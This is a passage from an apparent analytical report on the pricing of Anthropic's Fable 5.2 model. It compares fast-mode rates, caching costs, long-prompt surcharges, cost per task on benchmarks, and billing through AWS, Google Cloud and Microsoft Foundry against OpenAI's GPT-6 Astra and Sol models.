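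| Model | Standard input / output | Fast input / output | Fast price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 6 times |
| Opus 4.8 and 5 | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | 2 times |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | none listed | n/a |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 times |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 2 times |

Franzen found no listed fast rate for Fable 5.1, so the November release gave Fable users a new fast option as well as a lower price. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs a little over half as much per token as Opus's did in the spring.

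Anthropic retires fast mode on older models fairly quickly. It removed the feature from Opus 4.7 on July 24, 2026, about a month after announcing the change, and set November 30 as the removal date for Opus 4.8. Software that still requests fast mode on a model after its removal can fail, so teams that depend on the feature need to keep moving to newer models.

### Where Fable 5.2 has fast mode

Fast mode is available on fewer platforms than Fable 5.2. The table lists requests from a company's own software separately from the `/fast` command in Claude Code.

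| Platform | Fast requests to Fable 5.2 | `/fast` in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Yes | Not listed |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Yes, at prices and limits set by Google | Yes, with conditions |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Yes, through a separate deployment | No |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | No, only Opus 5.5 | No |
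| Claude Platform on AWS | No | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | No |

Anthropic's API pages list Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications, among the platforms with fast mode, while the Claude Code pages exclude Foundry. Both can be correct, because one set of pages describes the API and the other describes Claude Code.

On most platforms, fast mode is a setting on each request, and a command such as `/fast` can turn it on or off. On Foundry, the customer deploys a separate model, `claude-fable-5-2-fast`, and sends requests to it without the speed setting. Adding that setting to a request for the standard deployment causes an error. This difference is probably why `/fast` doesn't work on Foundry, although a company's own software can still use the fast deployment.

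An older English version of Anthropic's API page, *Fast mode*, lists only Opus models because it predates fast mode for Fable. The Chinese version and the Fable 5.2 product page are more current.

For Google Cloud, the Claude Code documentation refers to Google's Agent Platform, which appears to be the Google-managed service in the table. Users there need Claude Code 2.1.322 or later and must set their region to `global`, `us` or `eu`. Running `/fast` from an Opus model switches them to Fable 5.2, the opposite of what happens on Anthropic's API, so they may use a more expensive model than they intended.

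Anthropic's own Batch API and Priority Tier commitments also don't support fast mode, and Claude Managed Agents offers it only on Opus models. A team that wants a Fable agent in fast mode has to run the agent's software itself or use Claude Code.

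## How the price compares with GPT-6 Astra and other rivals

At release, Fable 5.2 cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable general model OpenAI sold. OpenAI matched Fable's prices eight days later, on November 17, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

The 20% figure comes from Franzen, who compared Fable with GPT-6 Astra's standard rates for short prompts. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists those rates as $10 and $50. OpenAI still charges them, so the figure remains correct for that model, but a developer choosing a model in December 2026 would normally compare Fable with the newer Astra.

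The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra each cost $10 and $50, and that both companies have since cut those prices by 20%, to $8 and $40.

The prices for stored text still differ. This table shows the rates for short prompts, in dollars per million tokens. The rates for the two Astra models come from OpenAI's current rate card, *Flagship models*.

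| | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8 | $8 | $10 |
| Output | $40 | $40 | $50 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Shorter cache write | $10 (5 minutes) | $10 (30 minutes) | $12.50 (30 minutes) |
| Longer cache write | $16 (1 hour) | $20 (12 hours) | $25 (12 hours) |

### Long prompts widen the gap

OpenAI charges more for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt has more than 272,000 input tokens, or about 680 pages by Anthropic's conversion. Input and cache rates double, and output costs one and a half times as much. The higher rates apply to the full request, including the first 272,000 tokens. An earlier OpenAI rate card lists them as $20 for input, $2 for cache reads and $75 for output.

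TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, which cites OpenAI's model page, reports the same rule for the new model. Its long-prompt rates would then be $16 for input and $60 for output.

Anthropic has no long-context surcharge on Fable. Willison (2026) reported in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that the company dropped the surcharge on its Opus and Sonnet models in March. At the time, OpenAI charged extra above 272,000 tokens on GPT-5.4, and Google charged extra above 200,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

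The next table shows the price of a short request, a long request and the agent job from earlier in this report, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens for a given task.

| | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens | $0.16 | $0.16 | $0.20 |
| 400,000 input and 10,000 output tokens | $3.60 | $7.00 | $8.75 |
| Agent job with a history of up to 500,000 tokens | $11.00 | $19.12 | $32.50 |

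Fable's price advantage over GPT-6 Astra grows from 20% on the short request to 59% on the long one. Its advantage over GPT-6.2 Astra grows from zero to 49%.

The surcharge also makes the price jump sharply at the threshold. A request with exactly 272,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $2.26 on both GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable, but one more input token raises the price on GPT-6.2 Astra to $4.47. Developers who use OpenAI's models therefore have a strong reason to trim a prompt that is slightly over the threshold, while on Fable they save only in proportion to what they cut.

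### Agents and pauses

The agent job makes 41 calls. The first 22 stay below OpenAI's threshold and cost $5.96 on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $5.39 on Fable. That difference comes entirely from cache reads. The last 19 exceed the threshold and cost $13.17 on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $5.61 on Fable.

A developer can avoid most of that by having the agent summarize its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens. Below that threshold, Fable saves 20 cents for every million tokens the agent rereads from the cache, or $2 for a job that rereads 10 million.

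OpenAI's caches have an advantage when an agent has to wait. Suppose an agent with a history of 250,000 tokens pauses for 20 minutes while a person checks its work. On GPT-6.2 Astra, storing the history costs $2.50. The cache lasts 30 minutes, so the agent can read the history back after the pause for 10 cents, which makes the total $2.60. On Fable, the 5-minute cache expires during the pause, so the developer pays $2.50 twice, or $5. Fable's 1-hour cache lowers the total to $4.05, still $1.45 more than on GPT-6.2 Astra.

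Fable is cheaper for an agent that rereads a long history without pausing, while GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper for one with a shorter history and frequent pauses of up to half an hour.

### Fast mode at OpenAI

OpenAI also has a fast mode, which it called priority processing until July 30, 2026. Like Anthropic's, it costs twice the standard rate and offers up to 2.5 times the speed. The two modes differ mainly in what happens when a customer sends too much traffic and in their guarantees.

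| | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output price | $16 and $80 | $16 and $80 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Advertised speed | Up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second | Up to 2.5 times faster, with more consistent response times |
| Rate limit | Separate from standard speed | Shared with standard speed |
| Too much traffic | The request fails with an error | A rapid increase can move requests to standard speed and price |
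| Speed guarantee | None listed | None for GPT-6 Astra, but available for GPT-5.6 and earlier models |

If a customer increases its traffic too quickly, OpenAI may run some of its fast requests at standard speed and charge the standard price for them. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, it takes about an hour to reach 4 million. The `service_tier` field in the response shows which speed was used.

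This is more convenient than Anthropic's error for an application that must always answer, because the developer doesn't need to write fallback code. The error may be better if the developer would rather have the application wait a few seconds for a fast answer.

OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes service credits for Enterprise customers when fast mode misses its speed targets. The more specific developer guide excludes GPT-6 Astra, so the credits may not cover companies that need guaranteed response times from OpenAI's top models. Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra is also unavailable to customers who require OpenAI to keep their data in the European Union.

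The two OpenAI documents also differ on long prompts. According to the FAQ, fast mode isn't available for them, but the earlier rate card lists GPT-6 Astra's fast-mode rates for long prompts as $40 for input and $150 for output. The FAQ is probably out of date. At those rates, the request with 400,000 input and 10,000 output tokens would cost $17.50, compared with $7.20 for Fable in fast mode.

OpenAI also sells an even faster tier called Ultrafast, for which Anthropic lists no equivalent. On GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast costs six times the standard rate, or $60 for input and $300 for output. On GPT-6.2 Astra, it costs three times the standard rate, or $24 and $120, through February 28, 2027, and then doubles to $48 and $240.

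Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch requests, which are slower than standard ones. OpenAI also discounts eligible background requests for GPT-6.2 Astra and some of its cheaper models, by 30% with a two-hour completion window and 40% with an eight-hour window. The example request with 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens would cost 16 cents at standard speed and 8 cents as a batch request on either Fable or Astra. On Astra, it could also run for 11.2 cents with the two-hour window or 9.6 cents with the eight-hour window.

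### Cheaper models from OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, a quarter of Fable's price. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. On work where that result holds, Sol threatens Fable's sales more than GPT-6.2 Astra does.

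The price of this tier had already fallen in September. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna cost at most half as much as their predecessors. OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient ways of running the models and caching text.

At standard speed and with short prompts, the two companies' prices now line up closely:

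| Model | Company | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | $4 | $20 | n/a |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

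The Muse Wonder prices are inferred from Franzen's remark that Fable costs twice as much as Meta's model. They are the same as the prices for Opus 5.5.

Luna becomes much cheaper per token than Haiku once prompts get long. OpenAI's earlier rate card listed Luna's long-prompt rates as $0.20 and $0.75, compared with Haiku's $0.50 and $2.50. At these prices, sorting or summarizing a very long document costs only a few cents with either model.

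Google's most capable model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was still in limited release when Fable 5.2 came out, so most developers would compare Fable with Gemini 4 Argon. That comparison depends on the basic rates and on whether Argon has a surcharge for long prompts, as Gemini 3.1 Pro does.

Models with downloadable weights don't have a single list price, because any hosting company can run them and set its own rates. A business that runs one on its own hardware pays for machines and electricity instead of tokens.

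### Why a token isn't a fixed amount of text

None of these comparisons adjust for differences in how much text a token covers. Each company uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same page can produce more tokens on one model than on another.

Anthropic says the tokenizer it has used since Claude 4.7 produces about 30% more tokens for the same text than its earlier one. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had the same list price per token, so a developer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 paid about 30% more to send the same document.

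The 30% figure compares new Claude models with old ones. It doesn't reveal how Fable's token counts compare with those of OpenAI's models. For the same text, the relative cost is

cost on Fable ÷ cost on rival = (Fable price ÷ rival price) × (Fable tokens ÷ rival tokens)

Fable's price per token is 0.8 times that of GPT-6 Astra, so the two cost the same if Fable needs 1.25 times as many tokens. For example, a document would cost $10 to send to either model if it came to 1 million tokens on GPT-6 Astra and 1.25 million on Fable.

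The table shows the result for other differences, again with short prompts and no caching:

| Extra tokens on Fable for the same text | Cost compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost compared with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% less | The same |
| 10% | 12% less | 10% more |
| 25% | The same | 25% more |
| 30% | 4% more | 30% more |

A difference in token counts can also determine whether OpenAI's long-prompt surcharge applies. If the same text takes 25% more tokens on Fable, a document of 300,000 Fable tokens is 240,000 tokens on GPT-6 Astra, which is below the threshold. Sending it to either model would cost $2.40. The surcharge would apply only to documents of more than 340,000 Fable tokens.

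The ratio varies with language and content, so an average from someone else's text may be wrong for a company that mostly sends code or Japanese contracts. Developers can measure it by running a sample of their own documents through Anthropic's token counting tool, with Fable 5.2 selected, and comparing the result with the input tokens OpenAI bills for the same sample.

The cost of output also depends on how much a model writes and how long it reasons. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a further reduction in output tokens on demanding tasks.

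GPT-6.2 Astra's list price per token is 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but in a small test by Willison, the cost of a task fell at one effort setting and rose at another. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At high effort, the drawing cost 18.37 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 11.55 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 37%. At max effort, the cost rose from 63.21 to 88.71 cents, which at list prices corresponds to an increase from about 12,600 to 22,000 output tokens. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so the exact percentages mean little.

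## What a finished task costs

A 20% cut in token prices lowers the bill for a task by 20% only if the model uses the same number of tokens as before. On Fable 5.2, with a 5-minute cache, one attempt at a task costs

cost per task = (fresh input × $8 + cache writes × $10 + cache reads × $0.20 + output × $40) ÷ 1,000,000

where each amount is in tokens. Anthropic sets the prices, but the amounts vary with the task and the effort level.

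All of Fable's token prices fell by the same proportion in November, so the comparison with Fable 5.1 is simple:

new cost ÷ old cost = 0.8 × (new tokens ÷ old tokens)

If Fable 5.2 uses 25% more tokens of every type, the result is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the customer saves nothing.

| Tokens used by Fable 5.2, compared with 5.1 | Cost per task, compared with 5.1 |
|---|---|
| 20% fewer | 36% less |
| The same | 20% less |
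| 25% more | The same |
| 50% more | 20% more |
| 2.5 times as many | Twice as much |

The cost also depends on which tokens increase. In the $11 agent job from earlier sections, doubling the cache reads would add 10 million tokens and $2, while doubling the output would add 100,000 tokens and $4.

In past releases, differences in token prices have not matched differences in cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5's token prices were half of Fable 5's, but it cost only 26% less per task for about the same score, so it must have used roughly 48% more tokens, weighted by price. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but used a third of the tokens on coding tasks, so the two cost about the same per task. On the firm's broader set of tests, Astra's token savings were too small to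 offset its higher price.

### Fable and Opus on FrontierCode 2.0

The most useful cost figures for Fable 5.2 come from FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Anthropic published them in its system card, the technical report released with the model.

| Model and effort level | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 45.3% | $6.72 |
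| Opus 5.5, max | 45.5% | $12.82 |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 49.1% | n/a |
| Fable 5.2, max | Below 49.1% | $44.70 |

At high effort, its default, Fable matched Opus at max effort for 48% less money, even though most types of token cost twice as much on Fable. Opus must therefore have used between 1.9 and 3.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The exact ratio depends on what share of the tokens were cache reads, which cost the same on both models.

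Raising Fable from high to max effort multiplied the cost by almost seven, and the score was still lower than at xhigh. This fits advice Mowshowitz relayed from Anthropic's developer blog to consider a bigger model before turning a smaller one up to max. Fable users have no bigger Claude model to move to, so it makes sense for them to try xhigh before max.

The figures don't show that Fable is cheaper than Opus in general. Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, where it would cost much less than $12.82 and probably score lower. A team whose tasks Opus handles at medium effort has no reason to pay for either configuration at the top of the table.

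According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers (the people who decide which changes a software project accepts) helped build the tasks for the first version of FrontierCode. Each task took about 40 hours of work, and a Cognition researcher reviewed each one by hand. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding test.

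Version 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, and Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the test itself, three times per task with its own agent software. It measured 46% for Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, close to the 45.5% and 42.8% in Anthropic's comparison. This is good evidence for the scores, but the costs in the table come only from Anthropic's report.

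With 132 tasks, small differences in score mean little. The 0.2-point gap between Fable at high effort and Opus at max is about a quarter of one task, and even the 3.8-point gap between Fable's high and xhigh scores is only five tasks. The cost differences are much larger, so they are more likely to recur on similar work. They may not carry over to financial analysis or legal drafting, which involve different amounts of reading, thinking and writing.

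### Paying for attempts that fail

A customer also pays for attempts that don't work. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the customer keeps trying until one succeeds, the average cost of a success is

*c* ÷ *p*

Somebody usually has to check the result as well. If each check costs *r*, the average cost of a finished task becomes (*c* + *r*) ÷ *p*. The next table applies both formulas to the FrontierCode results, using the score as a rough estimate of the chance of success.

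| Model and effort level | Cost per success, tokens only | With a $30 review of each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | $14.83 | $81 |
| Opus 5.5, max | $28.18 | $94 |
| Fable 5.2, max | At least $91 | At least $152 |

Once review is included, Fable's advantage over Opus shrinks from 47% to 14%, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. Review also makes a higher success rate more valuable. If only tokens are counted, xhigh effort would be worth using instead of high if an attempt cost less than $7.28. That limit rises to $9.80 with a $30 review and to about $24 with a $200 review.

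Real retries tend to succeed less often than the formula assumes. A model that fails because it misunderstood a project will often misunderstand it again. After a failure or two, switching models or improving the task description may be a better use of money than repeating the same attempt.

Franzen suggests that engineering teams measure how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent. Some early users report large gains of this kind. Joe Haddad, an engineer at Vercel, told Anthropic that projects his team had worked on for weeks with other models were finished and approved within days on Fable 5.2. Anthropic chose that testimonial for its launch, and it includes no cost figures.

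### Artificial Analysis's broader test

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. At max effort, Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 65, and costs an average of $26.54 per task.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with other models at max effort. The Fable 5.2 figures come from version 5.0.1 of the index, and most of the others come from version 5, which has the same nine tests.

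| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Fable 5.1 | 53 | $13.04 |

The GPT-6.2 Sol cost is an estimate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's. Fable 5.1's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, which appears to use version 5, because Fable 5.1 scored 66 on an older version.

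GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, second to Fable 5.2. It would cost at most $4.99 per task if it used as many tokens of each kind as GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI cut the main prices by 20% and the price of cache reads by more. That assumption is weak, because GPT-6.2 Astra used far more tokens than its predecessor at max effort in Willison's drawing test.

At max effort, Fable 5.2 therefore cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, even though every token price was 20% lower. It must have used about 2.5 times as many tokens, weighted by price. It also scored 12 points higher.

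Fable also cost 2.6 times as much as Opus 5.5. On FrontierCode, Fable at high effort was cheaper than Opus at max, but with both at max, Fable cost 3.5 times as much. In both sources, Fable was very expensive at max effort.

The French technology publication LeMagIT, however, considers the model worthwhile only at high effort and less effective at medium and low (*Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher*, 2026). It also calls Fable very expensive at full effort, despite the price cut.

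Other models also cost much more at higher effort. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at max for $10.04. Fable 5.1 cost $2.37 at low effort, less than a fifth of its cost at max. So a company budgeting for Fable 5.2 at its default effort level should not plan on $26.54 per task.

### What the $26.54 includes

The figure is a weighted average. For each of the nine tests, Artificial Analysis adds up the charges for input, cache writes, cache reads, reasoning and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then combines the nine averages using each test's weight in the index.

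The index weights give long agent tasks much more influence on the average cost than short questions. Suppose a model costs 50 cents per question on the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and $50 per task on the 70 research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. The plain average is $3.74 per task, but with the index weights of 10% and 15% for these two tests, the average is $30.20.

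FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15%. If each of its tasks cost Artificial Analysis the $44.70 that Anthropic reports, it would account for $6.71 of the $26.54 total, or about a quarter, so the total is plausible.

Running the full index on Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, or about 103 input tokens for every output token. At list price, the output cost $11,000. The input would have cost about $226,000 if none of it had come from the cache, and $5,660 if all of it had. The actual input cost is between those two figures, and the low cost per task suggests that most of the input came from the cache.

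Costs from different versions of the index are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra's main token prices have stayed at $10 and $50, but its measured cost per task has risen. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists $1.67 on version 4.1.1, and its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) lists $3.26 in late September. On version 5, the cost was $6.24. Fable 5.2's $26.54 is about 4 times Astra's cost on matching tests, but 16 times the $1.67 from version 4.1.1.

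### Why Fable 5.1 was both dearer and cheaper

Findings about cost already differed widely when Fable 5.1 was released in September. Artificial Analysis found that it cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, while Cognition found that it cost less than half as much.

Anthropic had changed only the price of cache reads, which fell by 75%. If cache reads made up a share *s* of the bill at the old prices, and the new model used *t* times as many tokens of every type, then

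new cost ÷ old cost = *t* × (1 − 0.75*s*)

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports enough detail to fill in the formula. At max effort, Fable 5 cost $3.14 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $3.76. Fable 5.1 generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and without the cheaper cache reads it would have cost about $5.16 per task, so its price-weighted token use was 1.64 times as high. The cheaper cache reads saved $1.40, or 27% of the $5.16, which means cache reads would have made up 36% of the bill at the old price. The cost per task therefore rose by a factor of 1.64 × (1 − 0.27), or about 1.2.

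The cost of a task can fall by more than half when most of the bill comes from cache reads, which are charges for the agent rereading its own history. If cache reads made up 80% of the old bill and token use didn't change, the new bill would be 40% of the old one. With cache reads at 36% of the old bill, as in Artificial Analysis's tests, the cost would also fall by more than half if the new model used at least 32% fewer tokens.

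| Cache reads as a share of the old bill | Change in token use | New cost compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 64% more | 20% more |
| 36% | 32% fewer | 50% less |
| 67% | None | 50% less |
| 80% | None | 60% less |

Either explanation, or both, could account for Cognition's result. Effort levels may also have differed. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort scored one point lower than at max and cost $2.72, 13% less than Fable 5 at max. A customer could therefore have turned the 20% increase into a saving by lowering the effort setting.

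A company can run the same 20 or 30 of its tasks on both versions to see how the November cut affects its bill.

### Using Fable as an adviser

In Claude Code, a cheaper model can do the reading, editing and testing and consult Fable when it gets stuck, so Fable generates only the advice. Franzen describes this as an alternative to giving Fable the entire job.

Measured savings are hard to find, but list prices give some idea of the limits. The example agent job costs $11 on Fable and $6.50 on Opus 5.5, so a customer who runs it on Opus can spend up to $4.50 on advice from Fable before the total exceeds the cost of using Fable throughout. Each consultation costs 92 cents if Fable reads 100,000 tokens of history as fresh input and writes 3,000 tokens of thinking and advice, so the customer could afford four.

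Sending a 10,000-token summary instead of the full history cuts the price of a consultation to 20 cents, so the same $4.50 pays for 22. But the cheaper model may leave an important detail out of the summary, especially if it hasn't identified the cause of the problem.

Sonnet 5.5 would complete the task for $3.25 if it used the same number of tokens. That leaves $7.75 for advice, enough for eight consultations with the full history. But a weaker model may take more steps, need more consultations or fail to request one when it should, and any of these would reduce the saving.

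Some teams divide the work between models before it starts. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an engineer at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes pairing Fable 5 with faster, lighter models for routine work. The article's title refers to "the hardest 1% of problems". If routine tasks cost $1 each on a cheaper model and the hardest 1% cost $25 each on Fable, the average is $1.24 per task. Sending every task to Fable could cost many times that, even if Fable handled the routine ones efficiently.

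Fable can also be the coordinator. Matt Lee, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compared Fable 5.2 to an incident commander that sends faster models to gather information. The cost then depends on how much of their output Fable has to read. Full logs cost more than short reports because they add more text to Fable's history, and the customer pays for that text to be stored and reread.

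### The falling cost of a given result

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. The 20% cut in Fable's token prices equals roughly one month of that decline.

Costs can fall even faster over short periods. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task, and Artificial Analysis published its first articles on the two models only 75 days apart. At Epoch AI's average rate of decline, the cost after 75 days would have been about 59% of the original.

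Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of performance, which a cheaper model usually reaches later, so the best model available won't necessarily cost less per task each year. Fable's cost at max effort doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Customers benefit from the trend mainly by moving a task to a cheaper model once one can do it well enough. If a company moved its hardest work to Fable this autumn, a cheaper model may be able to do part of it within a few months.

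## Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

Companies can also buy Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry and pay for it on their existing cloud bill. AWS and Google Cloud each sell Claude in two ways. Anthropic runs the model and sets the price in one, and the cloud company does both in the other. Foundry has two hosting arrangements but offers Fable 5.2 under only one.

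| Offering | Who runs the model | Who sets the price | Where the charge appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS bill, through AWS Marketplace |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | AWS bill |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google Cloud Marketplace |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google | Google Cloud bill |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Azure bill, through Azure Marketplace |

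### Which offerings have Fable 5.2

Microsoft (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on Foundry on November 9, the day Anthropic released the model. The announcement lists the standard and fast versions as generally available and "Hosted on Anthropic". Companies using Foundry therefore can't keep their Fable 5.2 processing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, although they still pay through Azure. Customers who want Mythos 5.2 have to ask their Microsoft account team and pass Anthropic's verification.

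Google Cloud has had two Claude offerings since October 23, when the Anthropic-managed one became generally available (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*). Fable 5.2 later became available on both, according to Anthropic's product page.

For Amazon, the same page lists only "Amazon Web Services", which could mean Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS or both. AWS offered Fable 5 through both services in June (AWS, 2026) and did the same with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Fable 5.2 is probably on both too, but a company that depends on Bedrock should check its region's model list before planning a move.

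### Claude Consumption Units

Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry bill in Claude Consumption Units (CCUs), which always cost one cent each. Anthropic first prices the customer's tokens in dollars at its standard rates, then subtracts any negotiated discount, and finally converts the result to units:

units = charge at standard rates × (1 − discount) ÷ $0.01

The $11.00 agent job from earlier sections appears as 1,100 units, or 990 with a 10% discount. The price of a unit doesn't change, so to confirm a discount, a customer has to compare the number of units with the charge at standard rates.

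Because of this conversion, these customers also get Anthropic's price cuts. The same job would have come to 1,375 units on Fable 5.1 if both models used the same number of tokens. Other charges can be converted the same way. For example, an hour of running time in Claude Managed Agents adds 8 units on Claude Platform on AWS.

Anthropic reports the total to the cloud marketplace every hour, and the customer gets a monthly invoice with a single line for all Claude usage. That line doesn't break usage down by model or request, so 1,100 units could be one agent job on Fable or 5,500 short requests to Haiku.

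AWS customers can see a breakdown in real time in the Claude Console, which they open from the AWS Console. AWS Cost Explorer shows only the total. For Foundry, Anthropic lists only Azure Cost Management, which also shows only the total. A company on Foundry that wants to divide the bill among its teams should therefore record the model and token counts from every response and apply the rates itself.

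Customers pay for CCUs after they use them and can't buy prepaid credits. With no balance to run out, an agent stuck in a loop can keep running up charges, so spending limits and alerts matter more here than on a prepaid account.

### Regional processing

Anthropic's 10% surcharge for US-only processing also applies to Claude Platform on AWS and to Google Cloud's Anthropic-managed service. It raises the price of the agent job from $11.00 to $12.10, or from 1,100 to 1,210 units on AWS.

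Microsoft's and Anthropic's documents conflict on Foundry. Microsoft's price table lists $8 for input and $40 for output under both "Global Standard" and "US DataZone", the deployment type that keeps processing in the United States. Anthropic's pricing documentation applies the 10% surcharge to US Data Zone deployments. It also describes them as an option for models hosted on Azure, but Fable 5.2 is not hosted there. Microsoft may have listed only the base price, so it is safer to budget $8.80 and $44 for US DataZone.

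A small test could show whether the surcharge applies. A request with 100,000 tokens of fresh input would add 80 units without the surcharge and 88 with it. Every 1,000 output tokens would add another 4 units, or 4.4 with the surcharge. The test should run during an hour with no other Claude usage, since Azure shows only a combined total.

The 10% rule doesn't apply to the services that Amazon and Google run. A company that needs US-only processing should compare those services' US rates with $8.80 and $44, because comparing them with the global $8 and $40 would make them look worse than they are.

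Amazon's and Google's services also give customers more control over where their requests are processed. Amazon's Bedrock documentation for Fable 5.1 lists one endpoint (a web address for requests) that offers US or worldwide routing, and another that takes the name of an AWS region. AWS also made Fable 5.1 available on Bedrock in AWS GovCloud (US), which it markets to customers in regulated industries. Google's service accepts `eu` as a region in Claude Code, while Anthropic's price list covers only `us` and `global`.

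### Current prices across the clouds

The next table shows prices per million input and output tokens, along with the cost of the agent job before any negotiated discount.

| Where the customer buys Fable 5.2 | Global price | US-only price | Agent job, global | Agent job, US-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | $8 / $40 | $8.80 / $44 | $11.00 | $12.10 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | $8 / $40 | $8.80 / $44 | $11.00 | $12.10 |
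| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | $8 / $40 | $8.80 / $44 | $11.00 | $12.10 |
| Microsoft Foundry | $8 / $40 | $8 / $40 (Microsoft) or $8.80 / $44 (Anthropic) | $11.00 | $11.00 or $12.10 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Set by Amazon | Set by Amazon | Varies | Varies |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Set by Google | Set by Google | Varies | Varies |

Using a cloud service does not add to the list price when Anthropic runs the model. Microsoft's table also lists the same rates as Anthropic for cache reads, 5-minute cache writes and batch requests.

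Buyers using Bedrock or Google's own service should check the cache rates as well as the input and output prices. If a cloud company matched Anthropic's other prices but charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads, as is usual for Claude models, the agent job would cost $17 instead of $11. The difference in cache rates wouldn't affect the cost of a chatbot that never reuses a prompt.

Amazon and Google can also change their prices at different times from Anthropic. The 20% cut in November applies to Anthropic's own rates, so a Bedrock customer's bill may not have fallen by the same amount on the same day.

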